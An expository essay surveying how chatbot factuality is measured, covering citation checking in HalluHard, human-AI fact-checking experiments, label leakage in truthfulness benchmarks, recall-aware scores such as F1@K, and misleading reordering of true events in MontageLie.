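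*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, treats factuality and transparency as separate criteria for evaluating chatbots. Transparency covers whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty, distinguishes fact from opinion and cites good sources. A chatbot with excellent citations could therefore score well on transparency while sounding too certain, which is a reason to score stated certainty separately.

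## Citations, explanations and the reliability of the checker

A citation lets a reader check a claim, but it can also make the claim look checked to someone who never opens the source, much as the sentence "I double-checked this" would. A person or model that checks claims may similarly accept one because it comes with a reference, an explanation or a confidence score, rather than because a source supports it.

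### Citations on supported and unsupported sentences

In FActScore's data from 2023, sentences with citations were no more likely to be accurate than sentences without them. PerplexityAI, the system with a search engine, cited sources for some sentences in its biographies. Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and on 37.6% of those it did not.

Bayes' rule shows what a reader should make of such a citation:

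odds of support after seeing a citation = odds before × (36.0 / 37.6).

A reader who gives a sentence a 50% chance of being supported should lower that to 49% on seeing a citation. If only 9% of the unsupported sentences had carried citations, the reader could have raised it to 80%.

The figures come from a single system, and the annotators compared its sentences with Wikipedia, not with the cited pages. Some sentences judged unsupported may therefore have had good support on another website. Still, trusting the cited sentences more than the others would not have helped a reader.

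### Checking the citation as well as the claim

A checker can treat a citation as another claim in the answer. Dongyang Fan and three colleagues built a benchmark on this idea in 2026. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* describes 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. The chatbot must cite sources for its factual claims. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers.

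For the three subjects other than coding, the checking has four steps:

1. **Extract.** A model lists the works that the answer cites, each with the passage that relies on it, copied word for word. In the instructions for legal questions, it skips works that the answer only mentions, as well as hedges and other expressions of uncertainty.
2. **Search.** The judge, also a language model, looks for the cited work on the web.
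3. **Read.** It fetches the full text where it can, including PDF files.
4. **Decide.** It applies two tests. The reference test asks whether the work exists and matches the details in the citation. The content test asks whether the work fully supports what the answer attributes to it.

A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. The judge checks five randomly chosen claims from each answer, so long answers don't count for more than short ones.

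One example on the benchmark's site concerns SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI researchers published in 2024. A user asks for a straightforward way to test chatbots for hallucinations. The chatbot recommends SimpleQA, cites its paper, and adds that the questions cover "diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the citation is correct, so the claim passes the reference test. But it fails the content test, because the researchers wanted questions whose "reference answers should not change over time". A reader who looked up the title would find the right paper and might not check what it says.

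A FActScore-style extractor would probably split that sentence into several claims and mark only the one about time-sensitive knowledge as wrong, while HalluHard rejects the whole passage. Larger units fail more often, so subtracting a HalluHard rate from 100% doesn't give a figure comparable to a FActScore.

For coding questions, the developers have GPT-5-mini check the whole answer at once rather than claim by claim. It looks for invented packages, wrong installation steps and functions that do not exist, and the answer fails if it contains even one such error. The judge needs the whole answer because a function may be defined in one place and called in another. If it searched the web for the call alone, it would find nothing and report the function as invented.

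### Real sources that do not support the claim

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best in the original tests, hallucinating in about 30% of cases on average across the four subjects. GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode with web search came second at 38%. Without search, their rates were 60% and 54%, respectively. All the models tested came out in 2025, so these rates do not describe the leading models of late 2026.

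The results for research questions show which of the two tests the models failed. The last column below is calculated from the other two. If 6.4% of claims fail the reference test and 52.6% fail at least one test, then 46.2% have a valid citation to a work that does not support them. That is 49% of the claims with a valid citation.

| Model | Claims that fail the reference test | Claims that fail either test | Unsupported share of claims with a valid citation |
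|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 75.3% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4% | 52.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 84.0% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.6% | 24% |

Web search removed most of the bad references. It was less effective at ensuring that the sources supported the claims, especially for GPT-5.2, whose valid citations still led to a source that didn't support the claim about half the time. Someone who checked only whether the cited works existed would have passed at least 93% of the claims from either system with search.

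Part of the gap between the two systems may come from what they cite. Claude cited encyclopedic sources much more often, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results, so they may have described papers without reading them.

A true claim still fails if it gives the wrong page number or goes slightly beyond its source. The benchmark measures whether readers could rely on the citation, which is a stricter test than whether they would end up with a false belief.

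HalluHard also found that, depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. HalluHard attributes this to models treating their own earlier text as material to build on. A user who sees the same paper cited twice may take the repetition as confirmation, although the model may only have copied itself.

### How far people agreed with the judge

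To test the judge, two people independently extracted and assessed the claims in ten answers to research questions. Both people and the judge identified about 120 of the same claims. On those claims, the judge agreed with the people 97.0% of the time about references and 87.9% of the time about content.

That is a small sample. Even if the 120 claims were independent, sampling error would leave a range of about 82% to 94% for the true agreement on content. The claims came from only ten answers, so the real uncertainty is larger. The 12% disagreement rate also matters for the headline result. If every disagreement were a mistake by the judge in the same direction, a measured hallucination rate of 30% could mean a true rate of 18% or 42%. But the mistakes went in both directions, so they should partly cancel out in an average.

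Most disagreements about content between the judge and the human annotators were about how strict to be. One answer cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck in support of helping struggling physics students with questions such as "Can you draw a diagram?" The judge rejected the claim because the book does not contain those questions, while the human annotators accepted them as illustrations of Dweck's advice. The judge also rejected a reference because it gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. It was too lenient in an example involving a legal case over the trademark "Fish-Fri", where it accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that a human checker could not find in the court's opinion.

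The two people disagreed with each other over similar cases, so a better judge would not remove this problem. "Support" needs a definition, and two careful checkers can apply the same definition differently.

Access to the full text did help the judge, which agreed with people about content more often than SAFE did. SAFE works from search snippets, and in about half of the cases where the judge was right and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had too little text to decide. A cautious checker without the relevant page will reject true claims, even if wording doesn't affect its verdicts.

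For legal questions, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% of those about references and 86% of those about content. This is weaker evidence than the first test because the reviewer was asked whether the judge's decision was right instead of making an independent decision. A larger experiment on fact checking found that people who see a machine's verdict and its reasons tend to go along with them.

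### People who check facts with an AI assistant

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), who work mainly at Google DeepMind, studied how different kinds of AI help affect human fact-checkers. They are interested in what they call amplified oversight, using AI to help people supervise AI systems that may outperform humans.

The test set consisted of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users. Skilled raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated those labels as the truth. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for finding people to take part in studies, and screened them for general competence but not for skill in checking facts.

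The researchers also trained an AI checker, which splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains whether they support each claim, and gives a verdict on the sentence. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence is

confidence = (outputs with the most common verdict) / (all valid outputs).

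If 48 outputs are valid and 36 of them label the sentence accurate, the confidence is 75%. This number predicted fairly well how often the checker was right.

In the first experiment, 475 people rated the sentences without help. The AI checker rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while human ratings were correct 75.1% of the time on average. Taking the majority verdict of several people raised the human figure to 80.6%, still 7.1 points below the AI checker's.

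But people did better on the sentences about which the AI was least sure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Giving these sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy from 87.7%, for the AI alone, to 89.3%. This 1.6-point gain is the 10.8-point difference on the 280 sentences multiplied by their 14.6% share of the set.

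The AI made about 236 errors, but only about 111 of them were among the 280 uncertain sentences. It was fairly confident about the other 125, so no human would have looked at them. Even perfect human ratings of the uncertain sentences would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

### Evidence compared with explanations

In their second experiment, Jain and colleagues showed people parts of the AI checker's output as they rated the uncertain sentences. One group worked without help and nine others each saw a different display, with about 72 people in each group. The displays included a warning that the evidence might be misleading and that any verdict might be wrong.

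Only one display clearly improved overall accuracy on the 280 sentences. It showed the search results and the quotations the AI had selected, but no explanation, verdict or confidence score. People who saw it were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help.

Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right shows why the other displays did not help. "Better" and "worse" in the table mean a statistically significant difference from people without help.

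| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3%, better | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Verdict only | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | better | worse |
| Quotations, explanation and verdicts | 86%, better | worse |
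| Quotations, explanation, verdicts and confidence | 84%, better | worse |
| Two opposing sets of arguments | no clear change | no clear change |

(The top row implies that people without help were right about 67% of the time overall, a little below the reported 69.3%, so the benefit of quotations may be slightly larger than it looks.)

The explanation raised readers' accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A fluent explanation with references makes a wrong verdict as convincing as a right one, because readers who are short of time judge the explanation and skip the source. Readers have to decide for themselves what quotations show, and they can still use them when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them, which may be why accuracy did not fall in those cases.

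The harm from the confidence score is more surprising. The score was reasonably accurate and was always low on these sentences, so people could see that the verdict was uncertain, but they still followed it too often. Showing the verdict without a score did no clear harm, but the difference between these two displays may be due to chance. The harm from a verdict with a score was only modestly significant (p = 0.042), and the lowest p-value among the displays with "no clear change" was about 0.054.

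Showing people opposing arguments side by side stopped them from trusting the AI too much, but it did not make them more accurate. Jain and colleagues point out that this display had twice as much text as any other, and that they had not trained the model to argue for both sides. Many people may have ignored the display.

The experiment varied what the assistant showed but not its tone, so it does not measure the effect of a warm or assertive explanation. It does suggest that people checking claims should see the passage without the assistant's assessment of it. FActScore's annotators worked in much this way, since they had to find the supporting sentence on Wikipedia themselves. The assistant can still influence people through its choice of passages, and the experiment did not test an assistant that chose quotations to mislead them.

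### Practice made the help less useful

Jain and colleagues repeated the test of search results and quotations with 264 people, so that they could combine several ratings of each sentence. The majority verdict was now right for 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences. Together with the AI's verdicts on the rest, this gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, the best result in the study.

Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice rather than the quotations, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. By a third round of experiments, practice had raised the accuracy of people working without help to 82.7% on all sentences, from 75.1% in the first round. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with explanation, verdicts and confidence made people less accurate than working without help. Combining unaided people's judgments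 with the AI's still gave 90.3% accuracy.

An organisation that wants reliable checks might therefore gain as much from training its checkers as from giving them an assistant. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

The gains may be smaller elsewhere. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), people and AI together can outperform either alone only if they make different errors and there is a way to exploit the difference. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a wider range of tasks and found that people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items. Always choosing correctly between them would have added 8.9 percentage points to the AI's accuracy, but combining their judgements in practice added 0.4.

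### When the wording gives away the label

Developers usually validate a verifier by comparing its verdicts with a benchmark's labels. This works only if the verifier cannot guess the labels from the statements' wording. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tested whether a very simple program could guess them that way.

They began with TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions that pairs each of 790 questions with a true answer and a false one. Their program never saw the questions and had no knowledge of the world. It recorded six features of each answer:

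- the number of negations
- whether the answer opens with a negation
- the frequency of hedging words
- the number of words
- the average length of the words
- the variety of the vocabulary

A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, then combined these features to estimate whether the answer was true. It classified 68.9% of the answers correctly on questions it had not trained on, where guessing would give 50%.

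Most of the signal came from the count of negations, without which accuracy fell to 62.5%. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that this reflects the subject matter, because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial. For example, the correct answer to whether coughing can prevent a heart attack is "no". But a verifier that learned to rate denials as true would still do well on the benchmark without checking anything.

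The researchers ran the same audit on 13 other benchmarks and measured the result by AUC, the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the program can't tell true items from false ones by their wording. The AUC was 0.715 for TruthfulQA and 0.973 for HaluEval QA, a collection of accurate and hallucinated answers. The hallucinated answers in HaluEval QA averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a judge that simply marked down long answers would appear to detect hallucinations very well. HaluBench has the same flaw because 10,000 of its 14,900 examples come from HaluEval QA. MedHallu, a medical benchmark, had an AUC of 0.821, and length explained only part of that.

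Not every benchmark had the problem. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, scored 0.525, and PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, scored 0.509. FEVER, a large set of claims for testing fact-checkers against Wikipedia, leaked moderately. Earlier research had found that a program could predict FEVER's labels from the claims alone, mainly from negations.

As a remedy, Namjoo and colleagues remove the pairs that contribute most to the pattern. For each pair of answers they calculate

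b = Σ |β| × |d|,

where d is the difference between the true and the false answer on one feature, in standard deviations, and β is the weight that the regression gives to that feature. The sum covers only the features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the benchmark does on average. If true answers generally contain more negations, for example, a pair whose true answer has two negations and whose false answer has none gets a high b. The procedure removes the pair with the highest b, fits the regression again and continues until the AUC falls to a chosen limit, here 0.53. It then puts back any pairs that do not push the AUC over the limit.

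Cleaning removed about two fifths of TruthfulQA, leaving 476 of the 790 pairs, with an AUC of 0.528. The cleaned version is balanced only for these six features, and a language model can pick up many others. In an earlier study that Namjoo and colleagues describe, a small language model trained on the answer choices alone picked the true answer to 83% of TruthfulQA's questions, although some of that success may reflect knowledge rather than wording.

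These audits show that verifiers could exploit such cues, but not whether they do so when given a source. A developer can test this by running the verifier with and without the source. If accuracy hardly drops without it, the benchmark cannot show that the verifier uses its sources. The developer can also replace each source with one that contradicts the claim. If the verifier still accepts "No, coughing does not prevent a heart attack" when its only passage states the opposite, it is relying on what it learned in training or on the claim's wording.

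## What a true answer leaves out: LongFact and recall

Even a verifier that uses its sources properly can give full marks to an answer that leaves out the main point. Min and colleagues give the example of a four-sentence biography of Mary I of England. It says that she became queen in July 1553, names her parents, and explains that she lost her place in the line of succession after her father annulled his marriage to her mother. It ends with her half-brother Edward VI on the throne and Mary living with the humiliation of illegitimacy. These facts are correct, but the biography omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

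### Why precision rewards saying less

Suppose the biography contains 12 claims and Wikipedia supports them all, so its precision is 12/12, or 100%. If the model added that Parliament restored Mary to the succession in the 1540s, the score would be 13/13, still 100%. If it added this but got the date wrong, the score would drop to 12/13. Adding the missing fact could therefore lower the score but not raise it.

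A model can also raise its precision by leaving out true facts. Claims near the end of a biography tend to be less accurate. If the first ten claims are 90% accurate and the last ten are 50% accurate, the whole text scores 14/20, or 70%. If the model stopped after the first ten, it would score 90%, but the reader would lose five true facts.

Refusals have a similar effect, because FActScore leaves them out of its average. In 2023, ChatGPT's overall score would have been about 80% instead of 58% if it had written only about the best-known people. Min and colleagues acknowledge this can be unfair to models that say more, and they recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of facts alongside the score.

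### LongFact, SAFE and F1@K

In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a benchmark and a score that take into account how much information an answer gives. The benchmark, LongFact, has 2,280 prompts that call for long answers on 38 topics, according to *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026). Half ask about concepts and half about particular things, such as a person or an event.

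Wei and colleagues built SAFE to check these answers. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, and *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describe its steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone.
2. It discards claims that it considers irrelevant to the question.
3. For each remaining claim, it writes a search query, reads the snippets that Google returns, and uses them to write the next query. It does this five times.
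4. It decides whether the search results support the claim.

An answer with 64 relevant claims therefore takes 320 searches. The second step also removes some relevant claims, which then count neither for nor against the answer.

Fan and colleagues compared SAFE with two human annotators. SAFE agreed with them on 94.0% of judgements about whether a cited work existed, but on only 81.8% of judgements about whether the work supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the judgements about support, so SAFE disagreed with them more than twice as often as they disagreed with each other. These claims were about research papers, and Fan and colleagues say that SAFE works well for easier, encyclopedia-style facts.

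Wei and colleagues' score, F1@K, combines precision with a simple measure of factual recall, the share of the facts an answer should contain that it does contain. They avoid listing those facts by assuming that a reader wants K supported claims. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, give the formulas. If S claims are supported, then

recall@K = min(S / K, 1)

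F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K / (precision + recall@K).

An answer with no supported claims scores 0, so a refusal now lowers a model's average. The table applies the formulas to three hypothetical answers.

| Answer | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Recall@64 | F1@64 | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 | 0 | 100% | 12.5% | 22% | 100% |
| Long | 64 | 16 | 80% | 100% | 89% | 89% |
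| Very long | 96 | 24 | 80% | 100% | 89% | 89% |

When K is 64, the long answer scores much higher than the short one despite its 16 unsupported claims. The short answer scores higher when K is 8, and the two tie when K is 10. The very long answer gets no credit for its 32 extra supported claims because recall cannot exceed 100%.

F1@K does detect when a model becomes more accurate by saying less, which would look like an improvement if only precision were measured. Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu trained a model with 14 billion parameters using truthfulness as the only factual reward. On questions based on Wikipedia, its precision rose from 44% to 72%, but its recall@32 fell from 66% to 37% and its F1@32 from 51% to 42%.

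### Enough facts, but the wrong ones

Recall@K counts facts without weighting them by importance. An answer about paracetamol could give 64 true facts about its chemistry, history and brand names and reach full recall@64 without warning that an overdose can cause fatal liver damage.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *VeriFact* that K is also the same for every question. If a simple question needs five facts and an answer gives all five, the answer's recall@64 is 8%. If a complex question needs 192 facts and an answer gives 64 of them, its recall@64 is 100%. Jafari and colleagues add that Wei and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in answers from a group of models. Wordier models would have produced a higher K, although readers' needs would have been the same.

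The number of claims is also a poor guide to how much an answer covers. Jafari and colleagues compared answers to 200 LongFact questions against facts from web pages. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38, but the two models covered almost the same share of the facts, 44% and 43%.

### Error rates near 1%

OpenAI's GPT-5 made very few errors on LongFact. OpenAI reports that, without web access, the "thinking" version had a hallucination rate of 1.1% on questions about concepts and 1.4% on questions about particular things, compared with 0.7% and 0.8% with web access.

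At that level, an answer with 64 claims contains less than one error on average. Any model this accurate that writes enough to reach K will have an F1@K of about 99%, so the score hardly distinguishes strong models. The remaining differences may also be smaller than the checker's error rate. Fan and colleagues cite these results as a reason for building a harder benchmark, since LongFact's topics are well documented online.

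The 1% figure depends on the checker as well as the model. When Jafari and colleagues checked claims against only the pages they had retrieved for each question, GPT-4o-mini's precision on LongFact was 39%. GPT-4o-mini is a weaker model than GPT-5, but most of its failed claims were missing from those pages rather than contradicted by them.

A low error rate also doesn't show that a model's answers are complete. *IatroBench* (2026) scores answers to clinical questions from 0 to 4 for the harm caused by what they omit. In a harm-reduction scenario, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five answers, while Anthropic's Opus averaged 0. In an emergency scenario, GPT-5.2 averaged 0 and Opus 1.2. Two scenarios are too few to rank the models, but they show that the harm from a model's omissions can vary widely from case to case.

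### Who writes the list of required facts

Instead of counting facts up to K, an evaluator can list the facts that an answer should contain and check how many it covers, much as the Pyramid protocol does for summaries. In an example from Liu, Zhang and colleagues, a user asked why English was not the official language of the United States even though official documents were in English. Llama 3.1 70B replied that English was the de facto language but that the country had no official one, which was true until an executive order of March 2025. The reply had a precision of 100% but a recall of only 34%, because it never explained why. The list of expected facts included concerns about discrimination and civil rights.

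The result depends heavily on who writes the list of facts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues built FactRBench, a benchmark of 1,096 questions, with lists from two sources. For 649 questions that people had put to chatbots, the lists contain facts from four language models' answers that passed a web check. For 447 questions from Reddit forums such as r/askscience, the lists contain facts from popular human answers.

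| Model | Precision, chatbot questions | Recall, lists from AI answers | Precision, Reddit questions | Recall, lists from human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 77% | 81% | 17% |
| Mistral-123B | 85% | 67% | 78% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 54% | 55% | 13% |

GPT-4o helped write the first set of lists, which probably inflated its recall. But Mistral-123B didn't help write them, and its recall was also about four times as high on those lists as on the human ones. The questions differ too, so the choice of list doesn't explain the whole gap, though precision changed much less than recall. Language models may tend to mention the same facts as one another, in which case a list they wrote would miss the facts they all leave out.

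KLCF, a method from Li, Wang and colleagues, builds its checklist from the model's own answers. For each question, they sample eight answers from the original model, extract the claims and keep those that Wikipedia supports. They remove duplicates and unimportant items, which cuts about 38 true claims to 11. A second model marks each item as consistent with a new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. If 7 of the 11 items are consistent, 1 is contradicted and 3 are missing, recall is 7/11, or 64%.

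This makes sense for KLCF's purpose, which is to train a model to state more of what it already knows. It is less suitable for judging whether an answer is complete. If none of the eight answers mentions that paracetamol can damage the liver, the warning can't appear on the checklist, so leaving it out doesn't lower an answer's score.

Jafari and colleagues take their facts from outside sources and weight them by importance. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question, r, and for how central it is to the topic, s. With equal emphasis on both, the weight is

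w = (r − 1)/4 + (s − 1)/4,

and recall is the total weight of the covered facts divided by the total weight of all the facts. Suppose the paracetamol list has three facts. The liver warning gets two ratings of 5 and therefore a weight of 2, while two historical details get ratings of 2 and weights of 0.5. An answer with only the historical details has an ordinary recall of 2/3, or 67%, but a weighted recall of 1/3, or 33%.

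The weights are only as reliable as the model that assigns them. In medicine, an evaluator can ask doctors instead. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 29 physicians made 12,747 judgements about whether actions would help or harm patients in 100 clinical cases. The benchmark also measures the harm of doing nothing, so a cautious system gets no automatic credit for recommending very little. But few developers could afford well over 100 expert judgements per case for every subject. A company that writes the list for its own chatbot may also prefer to leave some facts off.

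### When a subset of true facts misleads

Some omissions give readers a false impression. Wan, Wu and colleagues studied this in *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), looking at discussions between AI agents, each run by a language model. They used 710 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,044 news stories, each paired with a yes-or-no question.

GPT-5 split each story into facts, about 12 for a Reddit post and 16 for a news story. It marked roughly eight of them as critical, meaning that leaving them out could change how someone answers the question. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned opinion, and wrote a post. The agents then read one another's posts and revised their own over three rounds, with instructions to keep the facts they knew as far as possible. After each round, GPT-5 recorded which facts were still in the posts.

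GPT-4.1 agents that could all read one another's posts kept 47% of the critical facts in the Reddit cases and 32% in the news cases. Discussion caused much of the loss, since GPT-4.1 agents that revised their posts alone kept 81% in the news cases. Agents run on Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept between 62% and 78%, depending on the setup.

Wan and colleagues then gave GPT-5 the full list of facts and the remaining ones, and asked whether the remaining facts alone would significantly mislead a reader. The table shows how often the answer was yes.

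| Round | Facts kept by any agent, Reddit | Facts kept by any agent, news | Facts kept by every agent, Reddit | Facts kept by every agent, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0% | 33.9% | 96.6% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 49.3% | 96.5% | 89.5% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 58.4% | 97.2% | 89.8% |

All the surviving facts came from the original story, so checking them against it would always have given a precision of 100%. One Reddit user, for example, had told a boyfriend several times that his passport had expired, and now planned to say nothing more and let him miss their holiday. A summary that mentioned the plan but not the reminders would be accurate but would make the user look spiteful.

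The number of surviving facts correlated only weakly with whether those facts misled (−0.26 for the Reddit cases and −0.31 for the news), accounting for about 7% and 9% of the variation. Which facts survived probably mattered more than how many, which supports the objection to K.

The exact percentages are less certain, because GPT-5 alone judged what was misleading. People did check its labels for critical facts by picking the critical one from a pair, and they agreed with GPT-5 77% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The figures for facts kept by every agent are especially hard to interpret. Those sets were probably very small, and GPT-5 may have labeled them misleading because they contained so little. Comparing them with random subsets of the same size would have helped settle this.

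*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better human evidence that omissions mislead. It studies news previews, which consist of a headline and a picture. A language model described what a reader would conclude from the preview alone and then from the full article. A preview counted as misleading if the missing context substantially changed that conclusion. The researchers kept only cases on which Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 agreed. Three people reviewed 1,000 of these and confirmed more than 94% of the labels.

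This method doesn't require a list of facts, but models may still miss omissions. Even with the full article, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL caught 42% of the misleading previews, and a 235-billion-parameter version caught 76%. Training the smaller model to compare the two impressions raised its rate to 88%. Chatbot answers are harder to check this way because there is often no full article to compare them with. An evaluator would first have to assemble a fuller account and again decide what belongs in it.

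## True claims in a false order: MontageLie and judging reasoning

A text can also mislead by changing the order of events, even if it leaves nothing out. Suppose in a story Mike hits Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes to the movies with John. A summary reads, "Amy went to the movies with John. Mike hit Amy. They broke up." All three statements are true, but many readers will conclude that Amy's evening with John provoked Mike and that she is partly to blame.

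*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) uses this example to introduce MontageLie, a benchmark of 1,303 cases that tests whether automatic evaluators notice such changes. The name comes from film montage, in which an editor rearranges scenes to give them a new meaning.

### How to build a lie from true events

Each case starts with a source, either a television transcript or a literary text, and a true summary of it. The sources average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. Zheng and colleagues turned each summary into four lies, mostly with GPT-4o-mini:

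1. **Split.** The model lists the events in the summary in chronological order.
2. **Shuffle.** A program rearranges the list.
3. **Rewrite.** The model writes a new text, adding one event at a time. At each step its instructions say that the next event happens after everything so far, and that the text should continue smoothly without unnecessary transitional phrases.

The difficulty of a lie depends on how thoroughly the program shuffles the events:

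shuffle degree = (pairs of events in the wrong order) / (all pairs of events).

In the lie about Amy, the movies come before both the violence and the breakup, so two of the three pairs of events are in the wrong order and the shuffle degree is 0.67. Easy lies have a shuffle degree of 0.80 to 0.90, medium ones 0.55 to 0.65, hard ones 0.30 to 0.40 and "extreme" ones 0.05 to 0.15. In a summary with ten events, and so 45 pairs, an easy lie reverses at least 36 pairs, while an extreme one reverses three to six and reads almost like the original.

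Two annotators, one of them a member of the research team, reviewed 200 of the lies. At every level of difficulty, they judged that at least 96% changed the summary's meaning and at least 98% left the events intact. They did not record whether a lie implied a false cause. Some of the smaller changes may swap events that are barely related.

### Why independent checks score at chance

Zheng and colleagues measured the results by AUC, which here is the chance that a true summary scores higher than a lie, with a tie counted as half. Guessing gives 50%.

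| Evaluator | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 50.85% | 51.06% | 50.24% | 49.65% | 50.45% |
| AlignScore, which checks sentences | 56.51% | 56.89% | 56.82% | 56.30% | 56.63% |
| GPT-4o-mini, judging the whole text | 68.77% | 66.39% | 63.17% | 58.57% | 64.23% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, and a better verifier would not have helped, because factual precision doesn't depend on the order of the claims. The true summary about Amy and the lie produce the same three claims, so a perfect verifier gives both 3/3. If every comparison is a tie, the AUC is 50%.

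The method could catch a false order only if the claims themselves stated the order. A verifier could reject the false claim "After Amy's evening with John, Mike hit her," for example. An extractor that rewrites claims to stand alone might add such details, but in MontageLie the order comes mostly from the sequence of the sentences, which a list of separate claims doesn't preserve. AlignScore may have done slightly better because it checks larger units, and a sentence can contain two events and the connection between them.

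GPT-4o-mini did much better when it compared the whole text with the source than when it worked as part of FActScore. Splitting a text usually makes errors easier to find, but here it removed the order of events, which the model needed. Even with the whole text, given a true summary and a lie, the model would rank the lie higher more than a third of the time.

### Checking the order as well

Defenders of claim checking can reply that a checker can also verify the relation between two events. Zheng and colleagues developed this idea into DoveScore, which checks the order of events in addition to extracting and verifying claims as usual.

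The extractor makes two lists. One contains events, such as "Mike hit Amy". The other contains descriptive facts, such as "octopuses have three hearts", which are true wherever they appear in a text. A verifier checks each item against the source. A third component, the sorter, then lists the supported events twice, once in the order of the source and once in the order of the summary. The order score, O, is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two lists. The final score is

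DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D,

where E is the share of events that the source supports, D is the share of descriptive facts that it supports, and α is the share of all the facts that are events.

Suppose the lie about Amy also includes the claim that she is beautiful, which the source supports. The text then contains three events and one descriptive fact, so α is 3/4. All four facts are true, so E and D are both 1. Two of the three pairs of events are in the wrong order, so O is 1/3. The DoveScore is 3/4 × 1 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.5, while factual precision would be 4/4.

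With GPT-4o-mini in all three roles, DoveScore reached an average AUC of 65.25%. That is 14.8 points better than FActScore with the same model, but only 1.0 point better than asking the model to judge the whole text, and 0.7 points worse than that on the extreme lies.

DoveScore's main advantage over a whole-text judge is therefore that it can show which events are out of order. Its accuracy could improve a great deal, because a flawless extractor, verifier and sorter would give every true summary a score of 1 and every lie a score below 1. Zheng and colleagues say the sorter needs the most work. It orders the whole list in one step, which takes less computation than comparing events two at a time but may be less accurate.

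Even small sorting mistakes can make an extreme lie hard to tell from a true summary, because an extreme lie has an order score between 0.85 and 0.95 when the sorter makes no mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, 2025), GPT-4.1 sorted historical events whose dates it could give correctly. With ten events, its average rank correlation with the right order was 0.88, which corresponds to about 6% of pairs being reversed. A DoveScore sorter with that error rate would give a true summary an order score of about 0.94, no better than many extreme lies.

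The order score also treats all reversals alike. "Mike hit Amy, she went to the movies with John, and the couple broke up" suggests that Amy was unfaithful, while "The couple broke up, Mike hit Amy, and she went to the movies with John" suggests that the breakup led to the violence. Each version reverses one pair of events, so both get an order score of 2/3. A text can also assert a false cause while keeping every event in the right place. "Amy went to the movies with John to take revenge on Mike" would not lower the order score, and if the extractor dropped the motive, the false claim would go unpenalized.

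### Whether newer judges do better

Nobody seems to have published results for 2026's leading models on MontageLie. They would probably be better at sorting events than earlier models. In Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman's tests, GPT-4.1 ordered only 45% of five-event lists perfectly and none of the 20-event lists, but GPT-5 with medium or high reasoning effort made no mistakes at any length. However, those models had already learned when the events happened, while a sorter for MontageLie has to work out the order from thousands of words of dialogue or fiction.

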